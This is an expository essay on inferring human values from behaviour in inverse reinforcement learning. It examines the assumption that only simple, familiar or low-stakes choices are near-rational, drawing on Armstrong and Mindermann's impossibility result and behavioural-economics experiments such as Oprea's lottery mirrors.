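# Trusting Human Choices Only in Simple, Familiar or Low-Stakes Situations

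## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Economists use it to forecast how households would respond to a tax that no government has tried, and computer scientists use it when they want a machine to pursue a goal that nobody knows how to write down. The inference is difficult in both fields because people make mistakes, and a choice alone does not show whether it was one. A taste for expensive coffee and a habit of misreading price labels can lead to the same purchases, and observing more behaviour does not remove this ambiguity. One proposed remedy is to trust only the choices that people probably get right because those choices are simple, familiar or low-stakes.

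### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward*, a function that scores how good each action or outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Chess has an obvious reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but scrambling an egg does not. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program instead observes someone acting and searches for a reward that would explain the actions. When the method is applied to a person, the reward represents that person's values, meaning how good each action or outcome is for them.

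The method works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward captured how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 percent.

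A reward alone does not predict behaviour, because some process has to turn it into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the *planner*. It covers everything between what a person values and what the person does, including calculation, foresight, forgetting, false beliefs and bias. A planner and a reward that together reproduce the observed behaviour form a *decomposition* of that behaviour.

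Suppose a shop sells the same coffee in a plain, cheap packet and a bright, expensive one, and a shopper buys the bright one nine times in ten. This behaviour can be decomposed into a careful planner and a reward for bright packaging, or into a planner that never considers the plain packet's price and a reward for saving money. The case follows an example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), where a robot fails to register that the person could not judge the cheaper package on its merits, and so infers that the person values flashy packaging. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot is so wrong about the available options that its estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

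Most inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance and solves only for the reward. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which a person picks better options more often without always picking the best. If R(a) is the reward of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b))

where the sum runs over all the available options and β (beta) measures how closely choices follow values. At beta zero the person chooses at random. With two options whose rewards differ by one unit, the person takes the better one about 73 percent of the time at beta 1 and 95 percent at beta 3. Economists use the same formula under the name multinomial logit, though Rawat and Rust note that they put the apparent randomness down to circumstances that the chooser sees and the researcher does not.

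The coffee shopper chooses the bright packet over the plain one at odds of nine to one. Under the formula, beta times the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so at beta 1 a learner infers that the bright packet's reward is 2.2 units higher. Another thousand purchases in the same proportion would narrow the margin of error around 2.2. But if the shopper wants to save money and keeps overlooking the price, the plain packet has the higher reward, so the estimate has the wrong sign and more purchases like these would not correct it.

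Specialists have long known of a milder ambiguity that arises even when the learner has the right planner. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice. When decisions unfold over time, one can also add a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtract the same bonus for leaving it. With suitable discounting, these changes cancel along every path except for a fixed amount set by the starting point, so choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that no quantity of data from a single environment removes this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the same agent in two environments fixes the reward up to a constant, if the environments respond to actions differently enough. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner, which a change of environment need not help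 resolve.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that knows more than any real learner could. It knows how the world works and the person's *policy*, the complete rule for what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to observe. The learner must now find a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π, where π is the policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner satisfies this equation. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given.

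The shopper's purchases are therefore compatible with a reward for thrift, for bright packaging or for harming coffee growers, provided the planner is odd enough. Acting on the wrong reward could do a lot of damage. *Regret* is how far a course of action falls short of the best available one, as measured by a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, while every reward remains possible, whatever the learner does on the person's behalf will have, under some reward, at least half the largest regret that any course of action could incur under any reward.

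Even knowing how an agent works internally may not reveal its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal presentation of the argument, describes an agent programmed only to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then a second button until the next flip, and so on. If the switch stands for coercive brain surgery, the agent values the first button and the outsider is overriding that value. If the switch frees the agent from tiresome social obligations, the agent values the second button. If the switch changes which button gives pleasure, the agent is rational throughout. One reader objected that such a device has no more values than a retractable pen. The reply was that many human values, especially those people have not examined much, also change with considerations whose relevance is unclear.

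### Three decompositions that fit anyone

A theorem that admits every conceivable planner may look too easy to be worrying. Machine learning has other impossibility results of this type, called no free lunch theorems, and they usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations to contrived ones. A planner that turns hatred of coffee growers into purchases of coffee certainly looks contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann exhibit three *degenerate* decompositions that are simple, fit any policy whatever and reveal nothing about the person:

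- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs the policy. The shopper wants nothing and buys bright coffee by rote.
- The reward is 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The shopper wants, for its own sake, to make exactly these purchases, and never errs.
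- The reward is −1 for doing whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The shopper loathes every purchase and makes it anyway.

Preferring the simplest decomposition, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce, does not rule out these three. Running the planner on the reward in any decomposition that fits the behaviour produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest decomposition. Simplicity also does not separate a sensible decomposition from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans against those wants, because the two differ by only a pair of minus signs.

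Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which the few extra lines really are few. They also conjecture that the sensible decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones, since it has to record which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition would have to contain figures of that kind, which the degenerate ones leave out. The conjecture is open to doubt, because whatever produces human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible decomposition might be the shortest description of it. Even then, the sensible decomposition would be shorter than all three degenerate ones but still about as long as its own negative.

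Opposite rewards can also explain the same act when both planners are plausible. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, each reward is the negative of the other. An observer could try watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but drawing a conclusion from that already requires many assumptions about how people work.

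### Why full rationality is a poor assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a *normative assumption*. It favours some decompositions over others, and nobody could derive it from observed behaviour. They compare this limit to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Yet people do work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being foolish. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour.

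Economists face the same problem. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) discusses choices between two goods that could come from either of two populations. In the first, everyone is rational, but half would give up a lot of one good to get the other and half would give up only a little. In the second, everyone has the same moderate tastes, but half choose irrationally. The two descriptions imply different conclusions about what would make these people better off, so an analyst needs some prior view about how rational they are.

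The most familiar normative assumption is full rationality, the assumption that people always choose what they value most. It rules out most of the odd planners, but at least one of the three degenerate decompositions is consistent with it, because a shopper whose only wish is to make the purchases they make is perfectly rational. It is also false, and people depart from it systematically, so their errors do not cancel out. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, count even the weaker assumption of near-optimal choice as a serious limitation. Their example is a viewer who is still sampling genres to find out which films they like. A recommendation system that treats every pick as a settled preference will get that viewer's tastes wrong.

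The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in 2015 when discussing what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that the learner has all the data and computation it could need, and Christiano thought it was still wide open.

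In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts their mistakes, so a machine that follows it can only mimic them. Christiano argued that to do better than people, a machine needs a model of their mistakes, which determines which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy cannot identify the right model of mistakes, because different combinations of values and mistakes predict the same behaviour. The assumption that a person is fully rational is also a model of mistakes, in which the person makes none. A machine that assumed this about the coffee shopper would keep buying bright packets and, given more shops to search, would find brighter and more expensive ones.

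Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes. A machine that assumes it can improve on the choices of a person who picks the wrong packet one time in ten, but if the person picks the wrong packet nine times in ten, the machine will make matters worse by "correcting" the one good purchase. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, if the aim is a reward that ranks all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of beta and no other error about how people choose. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases designed by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so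 a roughly correct model may be good enough.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole who can pursue one of two prizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is worth more, so an observer can't tell which one they value more. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals their preference to an observer who knows about the optimism. This suggests that the main concern is having the wrong planner, rather than an irrational subject.

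*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning the planner from data along with the reward. It acknowledges at the outset that the impossibility result applies to this approach, because with no restriction on the planner, either a term in the reward or a bias can explain any behaviour. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

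Christiano allowed that inverse reinforcement learning can work in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, because people behave more or less rationally in them and a simple model of their errors is more or less right. He doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company, but he left open the possibility that its use in simple domains could serve as a building block for something more ambitious.

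## What the assumption says, premise by premise

Christiano's remark about simple domains as a building block leaves open what a learner would have to assume to build on them. One candidate is a normative assumption that covers only a *trusted set* of choices, which the learner treats as nearly rational and therefore as evidence of values. Choices outside this set are *hard cases*.

An office worker buys lunch in the same canteen every working day. On joining the firm, the worker also had to decide how much pay to put into a pension and which funds to invest in. There are good reasons to distrust the pension decision. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25 to 43 percent belonged to it after six months. When the company enrolled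 them automatically and let them leave, 86 to 96 percent did. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) reports an experiment in which employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three portfolios labelled only A, B and C: their own, and two that matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

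The worker's lunch choices look more trustworthy than the pension choice. The worker knows what the soup tastes like, finds out within minutes whether ordering it was a mistake, and can order something else tomorrow. The proposal is to learn the worker's values from the lunch choices and use them to advise on the pension.

### The four premises

The step from lunch to pension needs four premises:

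1. In some set of decisions people are *near-rational*: they choose the best available option by their own values, apart from small or random error.
2. A learner can recognise that set without already knowing the person's values.
3. The values at work in that set also apply to hard cases.
4. The trusted choices, together with a stated rule for extending them, single out what those values imply in hard cases.

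If premise 1 is false, the learner mistakes errors for values in the only choices it treats as free of error. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a hypothetical cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. If a customer takes the soup because it comes first, the learner wrongly infers that the customer likes soup, and this error affects everything it concludes about harder decisions. Sunstein and Thaler go further, arguing that if the arrangement of the food significantly affects what customers select, then strictly speaking the customers have no true preferences about the food.

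The trusted set is useful only if the learner can identify it. Observers can recognise a chess novice's bad moves because they know the aim of the game. The learner doesn't yet know what the worker wants from lunch, so it can't pick out the good lunches by checking how well they serve the worker's values. It has to rely on outward signs instead, which is why premise 2 matters. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's real interests: the person accepted a default, the decision was complex, the person had little experience of it, someone was marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits fell at different times. An observer can check most of these without knowing what the person wants. The trusted set resembles Douglas Bernheim's "welfare-relevant domain", the choices that an analyst admits as evidence of a person's well-being.

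Premise 3 can fail even if the learner reads every lunch correctly. Beshears and colleagues give an example of someone who counts anything later than today at half its value. A task costs this person 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Beforehand, both figures are halved, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. On the day, the cost counts in full, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. The plan and the later choice therefore reveal two competing sets of preferences in the same person.

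The worker always chooses lunch for the same day. If the worker picks fried food over salad because they count future health at half its value, a learner that trusts lunch choices will apply the same discount to retirement. It will then recommend saving less than the worker would plan to save from next year. One could call the discount a bias, in which case the lunch choice was never near-rational and premise 1 fails, or a real value that applies to lunches but should not govern pensions, in which case premise 3 fails. Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices of this kind cannot show which it is without further normative assumptions.

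Premise 3 keeps only part of a much broader assumption. According to *Debiasing or regularisation*, welfare economists before behavioural economics agreed that people's preferences rank every pair of outcomes, are consistent, do not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and are revealed by their choices. Behavioural research then found systematic violations of consistency and of independence from context. A learner that trusts only lunch choices no longer assumes that choices reveal preferences about pensions. But it must still assume that the worker has such preferences and that they agree with the ones revealed by lunch choices.

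Even if the same values govern both decisions, the lunches may not show what those values imply for the pension. Suppose the worker expects to live on $20,000 a year. The worker's reward might be linear, with each extra dollar worth the same, or it might rise as the logarithm of yearly income, with each extra dollar worth less than the last. To avoid an even chance of gaining or losing one dollar, a worker with the linear reward would pay nothing and a worker with the logarithmic reward would pay less than a hundredth of a cent. No canteen purchase will reveal that difference. But a pension with equal chances of paying $10,000 or $30,000 a year is worth as much as a guaranteed $20,000 under the linear reward, and only about $17,300 under the logarithmic one. If premise 4 is false, the learner has several possible answers and no grounds for choosing among them.

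Economists who forecast the effects of untried policies handle this difficulty by writing the rule down as equations. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so past data show little about how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of how Danes own and trade cars under the high tax, and used it to predict what would happen under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The model's equations apply the preferences people showed under the existing tax to taxes they never faced. If the equations have the wrong form, the forecast can be wrong even though every observed purchase was rational.

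### What near-rationality does not rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate decompositions fit any behaviour, including the worker's choices of lunch and pension, and Premise 1 rules out only one of the three.

This premise rules out the decomposition in which the worker hates everything they do and always takes the option with the lowest reward, because each lunch would then be the worst available by the worker's own values. It also rules out the mirror image of the sensible decomposition, for the same reason. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* adds an assumption of near-optimality to handle this case.

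However, premise 1 does not imply that a worker who chooses near-rationally at lunch also does so when choosing a pension. A planner that picks the best dish in the canteen and the worst fund in the pension plan satisfies the premise. A learner could therefore infer the worker's tastes in food correctly and get all of the worker's preferences about retirement backwards.

Premise 1 does not rule out the decomposition with zero reward. If the worker values nothing, all the dishes are equally good, and whichever one the worker takes is the best available. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2016)* notes that no single experiment can establish that a person's reward is not constant, which researchers have known since they first formulated the problem. Excluding zero reward requires adding *strict preferences*, meaning that in at least some trusted choices the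 chosen option is better than the alternatives by a definite margin. Boltzmann rationality includes this requirement implicitly. When every reward is zero, the formula predicts that the worker will take each dish equally often whatever the value of beta, so a worker who takes the soup nine days in ten must value it more than the other dishes.

Other methods impose the margin directly. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations (2024)* selects, from all the rewards that fit, the one that puts the expert furthest above a poor policy, such as acting at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator (2026)* makes a similar comparison, and also considers requiring that actions no demonstrator took be worse by some positive amount. Both get a usable reward only by assuming that the person cared about the difference. Someone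 who takes one of two identical cartons of milk has no strict preference between them, but a learner required to find a preference will infer one anyway.

One decomposition assumes that the worker wanted everything they did. It passes both tests, because it makes the worker rational in every decision and ranks each chosen option strictly above the rest. It implies that a worker who never returned the pension form wanted above all not to return it. Thaler and Sunstein remark that the claim that people choose what is best for them is either testable and obviously false or a tautology, and this decomposition expresses the tautology as a reward function.

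Excluding it takes a requirement that values keep one form inside and outside the trusted set. If x(a) is what the person gets from option a, there must be a single function u such that

R(a) = u(x(a))

in every decision, whether it concerns lunch or a pension. A reward for "whatever I in fact do" breaks this rule, because it depends on which option the person takes as well as on what the option provides. The four companies show the difference. The enrolment default is a *frame*, a feature of how a choice is presented that affects what people choose but not what they get. If everything done was wanted, most recruits under one default wanted to stay out of the plan and most recruits under the other wanted to be in it. If reward depends only on what people get, then many recruits under at least one of the defaults made a mistake, unless the two groups happened to have very different tastes.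 The same requirement disposes of the planner that gets lunch right and pensions backwards, provided that both decisions involve something in common, such as money. A worker who prefers more money to less at the till cannot prefer less of it in retirement merely because the decision has changed.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in x. Beshears and colleagues mention people who prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests but buy Coke. If these people enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle, the label belongs in x and the purchase need not be an error. If the label only misleads them about the taste, it is a frame. The purchases are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which one holds. So the requirement that removes the last degenerate decomposition itself depends on a normative assumption.

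### Simple, familiar and low-stakes decisions

A decision is simple when it has few options and comparing them takes little calculation. It is familiar when the person has made it many times and has seen how it turned out. It is low-stakes when even the worst option would do the person little harm. These terms are easy to confuse because choosing a daily lunch seems to fit all three.

| Decision | Simple | Familiar | Low-stakes |
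|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway, for an experienced driver | Partly | Yes | No |
| A one-off bet of a few dollars on a coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| The daily lunch | Mostly | Yes | Yes, taken singly |
| Choosing a pension | No | No | No |

Simplicity, familiarity and low stakes each support near-rationality for a different reason. An experienced driver keeps a sensible distance on the motorway because of practice, although a mistake could be fatal and a beginner finds the same traffic bewildering. Few people have had any practice with a coin bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails, although anyone can work out that it gains 50 cents on average. Someone who refuses it might have a settled dislike of risk, or might be reacting by a reflex that would disappear after a few rounds.

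Low stakes are the least obvious reason for trust. A person with little to lose is under less pressure, but also has less reason to pay attention. Small decisions can also add up. Someone who buys lunch 240 days a year for 40 years makes 9,600 such choices, which together affect their health a good deal. Thaler and Sunstein cite a US Surgeon General report that 61 percent of Americans were overweight or obese, and argue that it is hard to claim that Americans eat optimal diets. Their point counts against assuming that people choose lunch well. It matters less if the learner uses lunches only to find out which flavours the worker likes, since the worker can be right about how a dish tastes even if they misjudge how eating it every day will affect their health.

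The pension lacks all three properties. Beshears and colleagues count 8,454 mutual funds registered in the United States at the end of 2005. They also question whether any experience could teach a middle-aged worker if she is saving the right amount. She will not find out until she retires, and she cannot simply copy older people, because each generation faces different financial circumstances.

Which choices a learner trusts depends heavily on whether they must be simple, familiar and low-stakes, or only one of these. If one is enough, the motorway and the coin bet both count as evidence, along with any errors people make in them. If all three are required, the learner keeps little besides choices like lunch and discards every decision in which people risk something important. It then loses evidence that lunch choices can't provide, such as what an experienced driver's speed in heavy rain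 shows about how that person weighs time against safety.

### Where the idea appears

The value-learning literature has no standard statement of the assumption. Its parts appear separately, and some of the clearest statements of them come from economics. Sunstein and Thaler suggest, as a first approximation, that people choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice-cream flavours, than where they lack both, as with medical treatments or investments. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they say that people most need help with rare, difficult decisions that bring no prompt feedback.

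These claims are about where choices tend to go wrong. A learner that trusts people's lunch choices must assume the converse, that people are near-rational when a decision is frequent and easy and the feedback is prompt. This does not follow, because people could choose ice cream better than investments and still choose both badly. Experience may not prevent errors either. Sunstein and Thaler themselves report that patients are far more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 percent are dead, and that doctors, despite their experience, are susceptible to the same effect.

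Beshears and colleagues come closer to proposing a trusted set. They write that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a legitimate preference. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may not, since workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund. To learn how much people really want to save, Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to the saving decisions of long-serving employees, rather than infer the answer from simple choices like the ice cream. This assumes that new employees share the values of experienced ones, which is a much weaker assumption than that one person's values carry over from choosing ice cream to saving for retirement.

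In value learning, the earliest explicit suggestion of this approach appears to be Christiano's in 2015. He did not set out premises or say how a learner would get from simple domains to the rest, and he thought that new ideas would be needed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* later examined a related strategy, in which the learner uses tasks where it already knows what a person wants to learn how the person plans, then assumes that the person plans the same way elsewhere. The paper concedes that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Such differences would suit the trusted-set approach, which depends on people planning better in some tasks than in others and carries over their values instead of their way of planning. John Rawls's method in moral philosophy has a similar structure, since it starts from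 considered judgments, which people make in conditions favourable to judging well.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, rely on a weaker claim. They model people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation, and infer these people's preferences from their choices. To check the models, they compare the inferences with those of human subjects, who also explain choices by systematic departures from the best choice. The comparison is a good test if people are expert at judging *other people's* preferences in simple, familiar domains. This can be true even when people choose badly. A colleague who sees the worker buy a doughnut every day after vowing to give them up can tell that the worker is giving in to temptation, and a learner could use the colleague's judgment even though the purchase was a mistake.

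Observers are less likely to agree in hard cases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgments about what is reasonable vary between and within cultures, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational. Few people face such lotteries, so the disagreement does not undermine Evans and colleagues' assumption about simple, familiar domains. But most people also rarely choose a pension, which has uncertain payoffs too, and observers may disagree about that choice as well.

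## Simple decisions: how much error comes from complexity

A decision can be hard even when it has few options and easy arithmetic. Suppose someone can take $10 for sure or toss a coin that pays $20 on heads and $2 on tails. The coin pays $11 on average, but many people would still hesitate, because it pays $10 more than the sure option on heads and $8 less on tails, and they have to decide how much each difference matters to them. If the sure $10 is replaced with $19 on heads and $1 on tails, there are more numbers to read but no trade-off to make, because the original bet pays a dollar more either way.

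*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) follows computer science in defining a problem's complexity as the effort needed to carry out the procedure that solves it properly. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) defines it as how hard it is for a person to identify the option they prefer. On either definition, a decision is simple when a person can easily work out which option is best by their own values. How easy this is depends partly on the number of options and possible outcomes, the arithmetic involved, and how visible the trade-off is.

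Premise 1 is more plausible for simple decisions if people make fewer errors when a decision takes less mental effort. Counting errors requires knowing what people want, so researchers set tasks in which one answer is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. They then compare people's mistakes on these tasks with their behaviour in ordinary choices, where the best answer depends on taste.

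### Lotteries with the risk removed

People typically value a 10 percent chance of winning $25 at more than its *expected value*, the $2.50 it would pay on average. They value a 90 percent chance at less than its expected value of $22.50. Both tendencies reverse when the $25 is a loss instead of a gain, and economists call these four tendencies the *fourfold pattern*. Many people also turn down a coin flip that would lose them $10 or win them somewhat more, an example of *loss aversion*. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains these anomalies as the result of people giving extra weight to small probabilities and to losses. Economists have long disagreed about whether the theory describes tastes or mistakes.

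Oprea tested whether the same anomalies appear when there is no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 each and 10 contain nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opens one box at random and pays out its contents, so the participant has a 90 percent chance of $25. Oprea also used a second rule, which turns the lottery into what he calls a *deterministic mirror*. Under this rule the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100:

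(90 × $25 + 10 × $0) / 100 = $22.50

The mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so it is worth exactly that to anyone, however much they dislike risk.

Participants valued the boxes by choosing, row by row, between them and a sure sum that rose in steps of a dollar. Suppose someone prefers the mirror to $18 but prefers $19 to the mirror, which implies a valuation of about $18.50. If the computer picks the $19 row to determine the payment, this person receives $19 instead of the mirror's $22.50. In the lottery, the same answers might reflect a reasonable dislike of the one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. The mirror carries no such chance, so the person gives up $3.50 without avoiding any risk.

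Oprea ran several versions of the experiment, with 673 participants in all. In the main version, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. They overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued the mirrors of likely ones, as they did the lotteries. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong, although nobody who chose cautiously could have lost money on those mirrors. People who departed furthest from expected value in the mirrors also tended to do so in the lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14 percent of participants showed the anomalies in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the anomalies were purely attitudes to risk. Oprea concludes that the anomalies are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that they reveal little about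 tastes for risk.

Simplifying the arithmetic hardly changed the results. In one version, Oprea replaced the 100 boxes with 4, so that a 75 percent chance became three boxes out of four, and in some tasks he replaced $25 with $20. He suspects that the effort lies in setting up the problem, by working out how one's preferences apply to a list of boxes, and that many people make a rough guess instead. Undergraduates who stood to earn five times as much showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, which fits this account. If it is right, a learner cannot identify simple decisions just by counting calculation steps.

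Oprea also switched from the row-by-row choices to another standard way of eliciting valuations, which changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. The method is a frame that does not affect what the boxes are worth, so at least one of the two sets of valuations must contain systematic errors.

### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants had wrongly answered at least one multiple-choice question about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors matched their expected value, while the median valuation of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. Across the whole sample, 21 percent of participants gave incoherent valuations,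 such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern even if attitudes to probability play no role. Suppose four-fifths of participants value every mirror correctly and the rest pick amounts at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The random answers raise the mean valuation of the 10 percent mirror from $2.50 to $4.50 (0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50) and lower that of the 90 percent mirror from $22.50 to $20.50 (0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50), but both medians are still correct.

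Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the error-free participants still show the anomalies in mirrors in their means, and argues that the median summarizes the data poorly. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and that errors fell sharply from one question to the next. He accepts that some participants may have answered almost at random, but considers this one of the shortcuts people take when something is hard to value, which he designed the mirrors to measure.

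Simonsohn agrees that past experimenters paid too little attention to errors of this kind. But he doubts that an unusually confusing experiment can show how common these errors were in clearer ones. If the boxes caused most of the confusion, the experiment reveals little about how well people judge lotteries they understand.

Even if people valued lotteries and mirrors identically, the causes could differ. Someone might undervalue a mirror out of carelessness and a lottery because they dislike risk. The correlation across people makes a common cause more likely, but it does not show that this cause explains all of their behaviour with lotteries.

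Asking people to choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $25 avoids part of the problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern. Such experiments have given conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, but Simonsohn reports one by Wu in which people treated them very differently.

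*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test, in which more than 4,000 participants chose between options such as a sure sum and a gamble that paid $30 with a known probability. The sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's expected value in about half the tasks and a dollar below it in the rest, so anyone who maximised expected value would take it about half the time. In the riskless tasks, a fixed payment that participants had to calculate replaced the gamble, and the larger payment was the only right answer. The error rates below also cover riskless tasks in which participants had to calculate both payments.

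| Version of the experiment | Took the sure sum, risky tasks | Took the equivalent option, riskless tasks | Errors, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Participants described each option before choosing | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Display modelled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| The same display, with clearer instructions and a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% | 27% |

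When the experimenters made the absence of risk obvious, most of the bias towards the sure sum disappeared from the riskless tasks. When the risk was real, people still took the sure sum about three-quarters of the time. The descriptions participants gave before choosing suggest that one reason for the bias was that some people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. Those who did so took the sure sum 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for everyone else. In this experiment, participants who made errors in the practice questions were also more likely to misread tasks later, even though they had received corrections. This weakens Oprea's argument that training had removed most of the confusion.

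With the reminder, people still chose the smaller payment 27 percent of the time in the riskless tasks, but these errors no longer leaned much towards caution. This makes it harder to dismiss caution about real gambles as the same mistake.

It could still be a mistake of another kind. Bernheim and colleagues checked whether participants understood each task, but the check missed about a quarter of the outright errors in riskless tasks, and they expect it to miss more when there is risk. Removing the risk may also remove part of the difficulty. *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) examines 948 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, each of which people had faced five times in a row. People's answers were less consistent when the gamble's outcomes varied more widely (a correlation of 0.53 between inconsistency and variability). People might therefore do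 well in riskless tasks and still misjudge gambles. Enke and Graeber regard it as an open question whether caution about small gambles is a mistake at all.

### Measuring the complexity of a choice

Enke and Shubatt built an index that estimates how complex a choice between lotteries is. They asked 1,148 people which lottery in a set would pay the most on average over many runs, and offered a $10 bonus for the right answer. The right answer doesn't depend on a person's attitude to risk. Across 2,220 sets of lotteries, the average error rate was 27 percent. They then used regression to predict the error rate from features of the lotteries. The resulting index gives an expected error rate for any pair of lotteries, including untested pairs.

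Error rates rose with the number of possible outcomes and the size of the payouts. They were also higher when a lottery involved losses or *compound probabilities*, which are chances of getting a further chance. The best predictor, however, was a measure of the trade-off between the two lotteries, which Enke and Shubatt call *excess dissimilarity*:

d(A, B) = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx − |EV(A) − EV(B)|

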